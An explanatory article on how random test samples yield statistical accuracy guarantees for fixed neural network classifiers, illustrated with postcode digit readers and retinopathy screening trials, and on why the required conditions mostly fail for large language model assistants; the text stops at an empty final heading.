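# Statistical guarantees of accuracy for neural network classifiers, and why they do not carry over to large language models

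## What it means to certify a neural network's accuracy

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, algorithms adjust these weights during training when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output.

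A fixed classifier is a trained network that no longer changes and assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of the ten digits. Its weights don't directly show how often it will be right, so people test it. Certifying its accuracy means using the test results to state a minimum for its accuracy in use, along with the level of confidence the test supports. The mathematics for this has existed since the 1930s, but it depends on a few conditions that a simple classifier can often meet and a large language model mostly cannot.

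### A network that reads postcodes

Sorting mail was an early use of such networks. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a digit reader trained and tested on ZIP codes from real US mail. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) presented a network for the same job. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, this network's 9,298 images came from mail that had passed through a sorting office in Buffalo, New York, and the researchers used 7,291 of them for training and kept the other 2,007 for the test.

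A postcode reader of this kind is a very simple fixed classifier. Software crops a single digit from the image of an envelope. The network takes that small greyscale image as input and returns one of ten labels.

The population for the postcode reader is every digit image it will receive in a stated use, together with how often each occurs. For a machine in Buffalo, that might be every handwritten digit on the coming year's mail. A style of 7 that appears on every tenth envelope counts for more than one that appears once a month. The network's true accuracy is the share of the population on which it is correct. Nobody can observe this number, because that would require the whole population with correct answers attached. A tester instead observes the measured accuracy, which is the share of a test sample on which the network is correct.

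Measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by chance alone. Two samples of 2,007 digits from the same mail would contain different digits and give slightly different scores. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that the statistical uncertainty made the Bell Laboratories researchers uncomfortable when their error rates on the 2,007 test digits fell to around 3%, only 60 errors.

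Accuracy on the test sample can also differ from accuracy on the population because the sample is unrepresentative. This is a worse problem, since a bigger sample does not fix it. The same group's first database held 1,200 digits written by twelve cooperative friends of the researchers, who had asked them to write each character in a box. Recognizers soon scored above 99% on it, and the group judged the data "too easy" and stopped using it. Ten times as many digits from the same friends would have given a very precise estimate of accuracy on their handwriting, but little information about accuracy on the Postal Service's mail. To avoid this problem, the tester must draw digits at random from the population itself. That requires a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure from which the tester can draw inputs with known probabilities. A sorting office can provide one because every envelope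 passes under its camera.

### The form of the guarantee

Such a test produces a statement of the form "with 95% confidence, accuracy on population P is at least x". *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states the guarantee in terms of errors instead. With a chosen probability over the random draw of a sample, the classifier's future error rate stays below a bound that depends only on that probability and the errors in the sample.

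The tester calculates x from the test results rather than choosing it. Because the network may have scored well on the sample by luck, x is somewhat lower than the measured accuracy. Suppose the 2,007 test digits were a random sample of the Buffalo mail and the network misread 60 of them. Its measured accuracy would be 97.0%, and the exact calculation would give an x of about 96.3%.

The 95% confidence level is how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated random samples, not how likely this particular x is to be correct. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, explains this for a range with an upper and a lower end by imagining 100 test sets from one population, with a range calculated from each. About 95 of the 100 ranges would contain the true accuracy. The true accuracy is fixed, but the calculated bound varies from sample to sample, and about one time in twenty it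 is wrong without the tester having any sign of it.

The bound in Langford's theorem depends on how many items the tester drew and how many of them the network got wrong, not on the number of possible inputs. The theorem allows any input space. For pictures of 20 by 20 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has 964 digits, and any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. Similarly, a pollster's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

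A guarantee of accuracy on population P applies only to P. In a competition organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), many entrants had error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training data, but did much worse on the official test. According to LeCun and colleagues, NIST then disclosed that paid census workers had written the training digits and uncooperative high school students had written the test digits. Both sets of scores were valid, but they measured accuracy on different populations, so a sound guarantee for the census workers' digits would have been no use for predicting accuracy on the students' digits.

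### What the guarantee leaves out

Accuracy on P is an average over P, so the guarantee does not cover any particular envelope. Under the same guarantee, a postcode reader with a true accuracy of 97% might misread envelopes at random, or it might misread every 7 with a bar through the stem, if such sevens make up less than 3% of the mail. In the second case, the high average would not help people who write their sevens that way.

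The guarantee also does not cover the worst input. Changing just a few pixels of a picture can make a network switch to a quite different label, a weakness that *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, calls fragility. Pictures that trigger it may be so rare in ordinary mail that they barely move the average. Someone who makes them on purpose is not drawing from P, so the guarantee does not apply to those pictures.

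Some methods examine a whole system instead of a sample. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applies one of these, probabilistic model checking, to small networks that choose actions step by step. The analyst first writes down a complete model of the environment, consisting of a finite set of states and the probability of moving between them under each action. A program then computes the probability that, for instance, a robot reaches its goal without a collision, whereas a simulation would only estimate it. The result is stronger and has no confidence level attached, but it applies to the written model. Nobody has a comparable model of handwriting, with a probability for every picture that a pen might produce, so for the postcode reader, sampling from real mail takes the place of the model.

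### Five conditions

The guarantee holds when five things are true.

1. There is a known population: the tester can say which inputs the system will meet in the stated use, and can reach them.
2. The tester draws the test inputs from that population at random.
3. The model is frozen: its developers settled on it without seeing the test inputs, and nobody changes it between the test and the use.
4. A scoring rule, the procedure that decides whether an output counts as correct or as a failure, settles every case.
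5. The trials are independent, so that an error on one test item does not make an error on another more or less likely.

Langford states most of these conditions in one assumption, that the examples come independently from a single distribution, and he calls it the "only unverifiable assumption" in his account. The rest are in his set-up, where the classifier is a function and every example comes with its correct label. He treats the distribution as unknown, and his bound holds whatever it is, so "known" in the first condition does not require the tester to know how common each style of 7 is. The digits only have to come from the mail in question.

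People often violate the third condition by mistake. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner tries to convince a verifier that a classifier is accurate. The only rule is that the learner must commit to the classifier before learning anything about the test examples. A team that tries fifty networks on the same 2,007 digits and reports the best one breaks this rule, and part of that network's lead over the others is due to luck with those particular digits.

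Even for digits, accuracy depends on the scoring rule. The 1989 network could reject a digit instead of classifying it, and LeCun and colleagues reported an error rate of 1% with about 9% of the digits rejected. Accuracy is about 99% if only the classified digits count, and about 90% if a rejection counts as a failure because a human clerk must then read the envelope. Either rule can support a guarantee, but the tester has to choose one and state it. The test set also included damaged characters, because the software that cut the ZIP codes into digits sometimes left stray ink or lost a piece. A fragment of a 7, for example, could look like a mislabeled 1. Such cases made up about 2% of the test set, and the researchers kept them in for the sake of objectivity. This was the right choice for a guarantee about real use, since a machine in service would receive the same fragments.

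Violations of independence are easy to miss. Digits by one writer resemble each other, so a network that misreads one of that writer's fours will probably misread the next. A thousand digits from ten people therefore provide less information about a city's handwriting than a thousand digits from a thousand people, but the usual formula would treat the two samples alike. If a writer's digits appear in both the training and test sets, the test will also be easier than reading the mail. When LeCun and colleagues later divided up NIST's test digits, which 500 people had written, they put the first 250 writers in the new training set and the other 250 in the new test set.

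### Language models, and an assistant for a shop

A large language model is also a neural network, and its basic operation is close to classification. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of an imagined model that, after the words "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, the system picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the result back in to get probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

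The process starts with a text called the prompt. The user types part of it, and the company that runs the service normally puts a system prompt in front, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not see.

Because of the random choices, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Gross therefore defines a language model as a function that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over whole strings of text, and each call draws one string from that distribution. Operators can turn off the random choice and always take the most likely token, but answers from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together, which change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Randomness alone does not rule out a guarantee,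 because each trial is still a success or a failure, and true accuracy becomes an average over the system's random choices as well as over the prompts.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant is a language model with a system prompt that contains the shop's rules on delivery, returns and refunds. A customer might write that a kettle arrived broken and the receipt is lost, and the model generates a reply. When the customer writes again, the whole exchange so far becomes part of the prompt for the next reply. The assistant can write any text, unlike the postcode reader, which has only ten possible outputs.

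The shop's managers would like the kind of guarantee that the sorting office can have, that with 95% confidence at least x of the assistant's replies are correct. They can run tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice. The difficulty lies in meeting the five conditions, not in the variety of things customers might type, since the postcode reader has its guarantee despite facing more possible pictures than anyone could ever test. Before the launch there are no customer messages to sample, and afterwards the messages change with the products and with what people learn to ask. The company that supplies the model may update it. Two experienced clerks may disagree over whether a reply about the broken kettle was right, and Denning (2025) points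 out in *Forecasting*, a column on when to trust a model's predictions, that validation requires a way to define and measure errors, which conversations and summaries do not obviously allow. The replies within one conversation are also not independent, since a mistake in the first becomes part of the prompt for the second.

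## How a random sample bounds a classifier's error

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 digits at random from the sorting office's mail, a clerk labels each one correctly, and the postcode reader gets 9,700 right, a measured accuracy of 97%. The tester needs x, the lower bound on true accuracy that this result supports at 95% confidence. The calculation is simpler in terms of errors, so let p be the true error rate, the share of the population that the network misreads. True accuracy is 1 − p, so an upper bound on p gives a lower bound on accuracy.

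### From coin flips to the binomial distribution

Because the network is fixed, it always gives the same answer to a given digit. It misreads some of the digits in the population, and a digit drawn at random is one of them with probability p. Testing the network on n independently drawn digits is therefore like making n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

Take a true error rate of 3% and a sample of only ten digits. The chance that the network reads all ten correctly is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, about 74%. For exactly one error, nine digits must come out right and one wrong, and the wrong one can be in any of ten places, which gives 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹, or about 23%. The general formula for n digits is

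P(exactly k errors) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n digits are the misread ones. This is the binomial distribution. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, a lecture note, applies it to a classifier's test errors. On average the measured error rate equals p, and its standard deviation from sample to sample is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true error rate of 3% and 10,000 digits, that is 0.17 percentage points, so about two samples in three would give a measured error rate between 2.8% and 3.2%.

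### The exact bound

The binomial formula gives the probability of each test result for a known p, but the tester knows only the result, 300 errors. The tester therefore tries values of p and discards those that make 300 or fewer errors too unlikely. If p were 3.1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain 300 or fewer errors about 29% of the time, so the tester can't exclude that value. If p were 3.5%, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The probability falls to 5% at a p of about 3.3%, which is the upper bound on the error rate, so the lower bound on accuracy is about 96.7%.

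This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. For k errors in n tests, it is the largest error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least α, where α is 1 minus the confidence level (here 0.05). Langford calls it the test set bound and argues that researchers should report classification results with it instead of their usual method.

The calculated bound is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true error rate p is. It falls below p only when the sample has so few errors that, given p, the probability of getting that many or fewer is under 5%. The error counts that meet this condition run from zero up to some cutoff. Because the cutoff itself meets the condition, the sample has that many errors or fewer less than 5% of the time. The bound therefore fails less than 5% of the time, and the tester doesn't need to know p.

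The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. Its chance of failure is usually somewhat below the nominal 5%, because the number of errors must be a whole number.

The guarantee needs only a lower bound on accuracy, because it still holds if the network is more accurate than promised. Most published error bars are two-sided ranges. A 95% range splits its 5% chance of missing the true accuracy between its two ends, so its lower end is slightly further from the measured accuracy than a one-sided 95% bound from the same data.

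### Two simpler formulas

Finding the exact bound takes a computer, because no simple formula gives it except when the network makes no errors or gets everything wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder answer that fits on one line. For n independent scores that each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured average by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With α = 0.05 and 10,000 digits, the margin is 1.22 percentage points, so the postcode reader's accuracy is at least 95.8%.

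That is almost a percentage point worse than the exact bound from the same data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that errors are rare. A coin that lands heads 3% of the time varies much less from sample to sample than a fair coin, but the inequality gives both the same margin, which is wider than necessary even for the fair coin.

The normal approximation treats the measured error rate as following a bell curve with the standard deviation given above. The one-sided 95% bound is the measured error rate plus 1.645 standard deviations, using the measured rate in place of the unknown p to calculate the standard deviation. For the postcode reader, this gives an error rate of at most 3.28%, or an accuracy of at least 96.7%, almost the same as the exact method. The approximation is very inaccurate when errors are few. If the network made no errors, the formula would give a standard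 deviation of zero and a lower bound of 100% on accuracy, which no finite sample can justify.

| Method | Accuracy bound with 300 errors in 10,000 | With no errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 96.7% | 99.97% |
| Hoeffding | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| Normal approximation | 96.7% | 100% (not valid) |

The exact bound is the best one to report in a guarantee about a classifier, because it is always valid and quick to compute. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for proofs, and for planning because its margin doesn't depend on the result. Unlike the binomial formula, it also covers scoring rules that give partial credit, such as half a point when the network passes a digit to a clerk instead of classifying it. The normal approximation is good enough for quick estimates when the sample contains many errors and many correct answers.

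The normal approximation also has corrected versions, such as the Wilson interval. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) uses the Wilson interval because the classifiers it tests were almost always right. One network made no errors on 5,000 test cases, and the 99% Wilson interval for its accuracy was 99.867% to 100%. The uncorrected formula would have given an interval of zero width.

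### How many digits to label

The clerk's time is usually the main cost of a test, so the tester will want to know in advance how many digits to label. Suppose the measured accuracy should be within one percentage point of the true accuracy, in either direction, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality allows each direction a failure probability of 2.5%, which gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²)

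or about 18,450 digits. This number is enough for any classifier, however good or bad. If only the lower bound matters, about 15,000 will do.

The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it to half a percentage point takes four times as many digits, about 73,800. Raising the confidence level increases the sample much less because confidence enters through a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence in a one-sided bound makes a wrong bound fifty times rarer but multiplies the sample by only 2.3.

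A tester who expects an error rate of around 3% can plan with the normal approximation instead, which requires about 1,120 digits for a margin of one percentage point in either direction. If the true error rate were 10%, the margin would be about 1.8 points. The exact bound that the tester calculates afterwards would still be valid, but wider than planned.

### When the network makes no errors

If the network reads all n digits correctly, the exact bound has a simple form. The probability of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

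n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

The right-hand side is close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 digits without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below about 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Under the rule, a short perfect test proves little, since a network that reads 30 digits out of 30 correctly might still misread nearly one in ten. Certifying 99% accuracy at 95% confidence takes at least 299 digits, and that is enough only if the network gets every one right. A single error raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n, so a tester who expects a few errors should label more digits from the start. For failures as rare as one in a million, the same rule requires about three million tests.

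### Why the size of the network does not matter

The exact bound depends only on the sample size, the number of errors and the confidence level. The derivation uses the network only to divide the population into digits it reads correctly and digits it misreads, so the number of weights in the network doesn't matter. If a network with a thousand weights and one with a trillion each misread 300 of 10,000 random digits, both have an accuracy of at least 96.7% with the same confidence.

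The number of possible inputs is missing from the formula for a similar reason. Suppose the sorting office replaces its 20 by 20 pixel pictures with 40 by 40 pixel ones. The number of possible pictures grows from 964 digits to 3,854, but a random draw from the mail still lands on a misread picture with probability p, so the binomial formula stays the same. Drawing at random makes the sample resemble the mail, including the parts nobody thought to check. The argument would work equally well for text drawn at random from a known population.

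A finite population reduces the margin of error, but the effect is small unless the sample is a large share of the population. Drawing 10,000 different digits from a year's mail of ten million is almost the same as flipping a coin 10,000 times. If the population were only 20,000 digits, the tester would have seen half of it, and the margin would shrink by about 30% because only the other half would remain uncertain.

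### Bounds from the training data

The network's size does matter when developers try to get a guarantee from the same data they used for training, so that they don't have to hold back labelled examples for a test. Training selects a network that does well on those particular examples. This violates the third condition, that the developers settle on the network before seeing the test inputs, so the coin-flip argument no longer applies.

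One way around this is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks and the allowed failure probability is α, each network gets a share of α/M, and Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(M/α)/(2n)). A network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 320,000 possible settings. With 10,000 training digits, the margin is about 333 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. A margin of one point would take about 1.1 billion digits. With a separate test set, M is 1 and the margin falls to √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

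Learning theorists have found much better ways to measure the variety of networks than counting settings, but the resulting bounds have often still been too weak to use. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana trained a network with two hidden units on 100 artificial examples, each made of 25 numbers, only one of which carried any information about the label. Even on this tiny problem, the best existing upper bound on the error rate was above 100%, and they describe conventional bounds as "hopelessly loose".

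Their own method bounds the error of a noisy version of the trained network. They add random noise to each weight and measure how much noise the weight can take before accuracy on the training data drops. The noisy network draws its weights afresh every time it is used, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits its average error rate. The bound includes a penalty that depends on how far the distribution of the noisy weights lies from a distribution fixed before training, so weights that tolerate a lot of noise add little. The resulting bound was between 100 and 1,000 times lower than the earlier one and was informative with only 100 examples. However, it was some way above the noisy network's error rate on test data, and it did not apply to the original trained network.

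A theorem from May 2026 makes the cost of using training data easy to see. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, proved that, for almost any standard network design of fixed size, a finite number of examples is enough to make accuracy on the training data close to true accuracy for every setting of the weights at once. Their result includes transformers, the design behind most language models, as long as the length of the input is fixed. For networks that answer yes or no, a sufficient number of examples is

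C × (K + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the margin, δ is the probability of failure, C is a universal constant and K depends on the design of the network. Hoeffding's formula for a separate test set has the same form without the K. So K covers the extra cost of judging a network on the data that shaped it, and the theorem establishes that it is finite without giving its value. Kratsios and colleagues call their result qualitative, and it gives a developer no number to put in a guarantee.

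### Testing until the answer is clear

So far the tester has fixed the sample size in advance. This can waste labels, because a small sample is often enough to show that a network is very good or very bad. But if the tester recalculates the 95% bound after every hundred digits and stops when it looks good enough, the probability of stopping on a false bound rises above 5%, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample.

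Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows for this. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues used it to certify neural classifiers in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018). A hybrid system, such as a cruise controller or a quadcopter, combines continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. Their networks took a system's current state, for instance a quadcopter's height, speed and tilt, and predicted whether the system could reach an unsafe state, such as a crash, within a set time.

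One claim they tested was that a network's true accuracy was at least 99.7%. No test can separate 99.7% from 99.6999% with a reasonable amount of data, so they left a gap of 0.1 percentage points on each side of the target. The test compares two possibilities, an accuracy of 99.8% and one of 99.6%. It tracks the probability of the answers so far if accuracy is 99.6%, divided by their probability if it is 99.8%. This ratio starts at 1. A correct answer is slightly more probable for the better network, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.996/0.998. An error is twice as probable for the worse network, so it doubles the ratio. The test stops with a pass when the ratio falls to 1/99 and with a fail when it rises to 99. These limits follow from the error levels the researchers chose, a 1% chance of failing a network with 99.8% accuracy and a 1% chance of passing one with 99.6%.

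A network that makes no errors passes after 2,291 samples, and each error adds about 346 more. This agrees with the published results, in which the shortest passes took 2,300 samples. A test with a fixed sample size would need nearly 16,000 samples to keep both kinds of mistake below 1%.

Phan and colleagues applied the test to six kinds of classifier on four systems. They tested each classifier's accuracy and whether false negatives (unsafe cases classified as safe) made up at most 0.2% of all cases. Only 3 of the 48 tests needed more than 10,000 samples. One type of classifier, a network with three hidden layers of ten units each, passed all eight of its tests, using between 2,300 and 5,800 samples per test. Poor classifiers failed after fewer samples. For example, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) failed the accuracy test on the quadcopter after 200 samples.

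The 2017 paper reports a larger set of 126 tests with the same error levels and gap, and accuracy thresholds of 99.5% and 99.8%. Eleven of these finished in under 1,000 samples. Two had not reached a verdict when the researchers stopped them at 50,000. Both tested whether a decision tree was at least 99.5% accurate, and the trees' measured accuracies were 99.60% and 99.52%. For that threshold, the gap runs from 99.4% to 99.6%. The answers of a classifier in that range fit the two possibilities about equally well, so they provide little evidence for choosing between them. The gap also affects what a pass means. In the 2018 tests, the 1% limit on wrong passes applies to networks with an accuracy of 99.6% or less, so strictly speaking a pass supports "above 99.6%" rather than "at least 99.7%".

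These classifiers are close to the ideal case for a statistical guarantee. The researchers chose the population, a stated distribution over the states of a mathematical model, and could draw from it as often as they liked. A simulator or a checking program supplied the correct answers without hand labeling. In the 2018 tests, half the cases in the population were unsafe and half were safe. The certified figures apply to that mix, not to the mix a quadcopter would meet in flight.

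### Choosing which inputs to label

When people supply the labels, a tester can sometimes learn more from each label by choosing which inputs to have labelled. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and errors are usually more common where the score is low. Running the network on many unlabelled digits takes little computation, and the tester can use the resulting scores to decide which digits the clerk should label.

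Stratified sampling divides the pile into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the postcode reader is confident about 90% of the digits and misreads 1% of them, and misreads 21% of the 10% it is unsure about. The overall error rate is again 3%. With 1,000 labels, the most precise plan gives about 690 to the confident group and 310 to the unsure group. The unsure group is a tenth of the mail but gets nearly a third of the labels, so the tester multiplies each group's measured error rate by its share of the mail and adds the results. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.54 to 0.41 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 1,700 labels to match that precision. The clerk would also find about 73 misread digits instead of 30.

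Unequal-probability sampling gives each digit its own chance of selection instead of sorting digits into groups. That chance can be proportional to how unsure the network is about the digit, for example, and each error then counts in inverse proportion to it. A misread digit that was five times as likely as average to be selected counts as a fifth of an error. On average this gives the true error rate, however poorly the network's uncertainty predicts its errors. But errors that the network makes with high confidence can badly distort a single estimate. If a misread digit had a hundredth of the average chance of selection and is selected anyway, it counts as a hundred errors, which adds 50 percentage points to the estimated error rate in a sample of 200.

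The practical benefit of these methods is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks, nine that classified handwritten digits or small photographs and two that predicted steering angles for a car. All the correct answers were already known, so the researchers could compute each network's accuracy on the whole collection and compare it with estimates from samples of 200, repeating every test 30 times. Most of the methods estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling, and two did worse. One of these first picks a group with unequal probability and then an input within it. When it used the confidence score, its estimates were occasionally far off, for the reason just described, and in a few cases they were better with 50 labels than with 800. Simple random sampling was the most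 stable method as the sample grew.

The other sampling methods did find more mistakes. On the digit networks, a simple random sample of 200 contained about 15 misread digits on average, compared with 38 for stratified sampling and about 70 for unequal-probability sampling by confidence score. This matters to developers who want failures to learn from. For a tester who only wants to know the accuracy, the results of Guerriero and colleagues offer little reason to give up the simple random sample, although 30 repetitions may be too few to reveal a gain as modest as the one in the postcode example.

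With a weighted sample, the number of errors no longer follows a binomial distribution with a single p, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply directly. The tester has to use a method made for weighted data, or a version of Hoeffding's inequality whose margin grows with the largest weight. *DeepSample* measured how far the estimates were from the true values, but didn't measure how often a stated bound held.

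Stratifying to improve one overall figure also doesn't give a guarantee for each group, because that takes a full sample from every group. In 2017, Phan and colleagues did this for two of their systems by dividing the range of possible states into a grid of 400 cells and testing the network on 10,000 fresh samples in each. In most cells the network made no errors, and the errors it did make clustered along the border between safe and unsafe states. In the worst cells of one system, the lower end of the 99% range was about 96%. A simulator can produce four million labels using only computing time, but no sorting office could afford to pay clerks for that many.

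If developers retrain a network on the errors they find, the result is a new network that needs a new sample. Phan and colleagues retrained one of their classifiers on its false negatives, then tested the old and new versions on 10,000 cases that neither had seen. The old version made 13 false negatives and the new one made none, so by the rule of three, false negatives make up at most about 0.03% of cases for the new version. But its false alarms rose from 9 to 71, and its overall accuracy fell from 99.78% to 99.29%.

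## What the guarantee covers in use, and how it fails for classifiers

The trial behind IDx-DR is a good example of a statistical guarantee for a real product. IDx-DR is a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, without a doctor having to read them. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized in any field of medicine.

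### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. The target population was people aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

IDx-DR sorts patients into those with more than mild retinopathy and those without. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of its performance, because if one patient in twenty has more than mild retinopathy, a classifier that clears everybody is 95% accurate. The trial therefore measured sensitivity, the share of people with that condition whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the classifier clears. Each is an accuracy on a different population, so each has its own sample and bound.

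The researchers fixed the criteria for success in advance. The results had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with at most a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly. To set the sample size, they assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5%, which required 149 people with the disease and 682 without.

Complete results were available for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues report that both figures exceeded their goals, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole specificity interval lies above its goal, but the sensitivity interval extends below 85%, so the trial supports a guarantee of only about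 82% for sensitivity.

The trial met most of the five conditions unusually well. An outside company locked the software before the first patient enrolled and denied its maker, IDx, access to it until the data were final. A reading center in Wisconsin supplied the correct answers from larger and better photographs. Three readers there voted on each case without seeing the classifier's output. Each patient counted once, by the worse eye, so one person's two eyes were not treated as independent observations.

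Random sampling was the weakest part, because the calculation assumes a random draw from all the patients in question, and the researchers recruited volunteers at ten practices. The participants did resemble Americans with diabetes in age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between sites. But with 198 cases spread over ten practices, they could easily have missed a real difference.

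Midway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy, so that they would find enough cases. This group included 101 of the 198 people with the disease and 218 of the 621 without it. The researchers adjusted specificity to what it would be among ordinary patients, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They did not adjust sensitivity, so about half the cases used to calculate it came from people at higher risk than the typical patient.

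Another 73 people finished the procedures but had no complete result. The reading center had no full grade for 40 of them. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, still enough to pass. IDx-DR rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor to use. Ten of these people had the disease, and counting them as missed would give a sensitivity of 83%.

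The FDA authorized IDx-DR for the population in the trial, adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. How the staff took the photographs also matters, because the classifier's inputs are photographs, not patients. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. If the software rejected their pictures, they could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three times more. On a laboratory dataset, an almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97%, ten points higher than IDx-DR's in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's stricter reference standard, the better photographs behind that standard and a less selective choice of patients.

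### Retinopathy classifiers in other clinics

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system under harder conditions, on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. The staff used no eye drops and could not retake pictures that the software rejected. They got no image from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so only 63.4% received a grade. In the American trial, the software graded 96.1% of the patients who had a reading center result, but about a quarter of patients needed drops and a third needed more than one attempt.

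Among the German patients who received a grade, IDx-DR matched an eye doctor's examination in 54.2%. This figure is not comparable with the trial's 87.2%, because the German study counted only exact matches on four grades, from none to severe, while the trial used two classes. Most mismatches were on the cautious side, as IDx-DR overstated the disease in 41.0% of graded patients and understated it in 4.8%.

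Many of these patients were outside the population covered by the FDA's authorization. The youngest was eight years old, and 101 patients had already had laser treatment on the right retina, which would have excluded them from the trial. Nearly half had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the trial. The German results therefore don't contradict the American guarantee, which didn't cover this mix of patients or this way of photographing them.

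Google had similar trouble with its own retinopathy classifier in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that the system needed better images than the clinics could always produce. Nurses photographed dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

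However, the system's accuracy in Thailand was good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients at nine sites. Retina specialists who checked the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8%.

UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from the same group of nearly 24,000 American veterans. The algorithms did worse than their makers claimed. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

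In a larger comparison from 2025, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. They used every consecutive visit over two years, and no developer had trained on the images, so the sample represented the local screening program very well. Sensitivity for disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Individual systems wrongly flagged from 4.3% to 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. For a single system, this false-positive rate could differ by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients, which an overall guarantee would not reveal.

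The false alarm rates are high partly because Rudnicka and colleagues counted an unreadable image as a positive result, since a person would have to look at it. The makers of 17 other systems, including IDx-DR, were invited but did not take part, so the full range on the market may be wider.

### Many models, one test set

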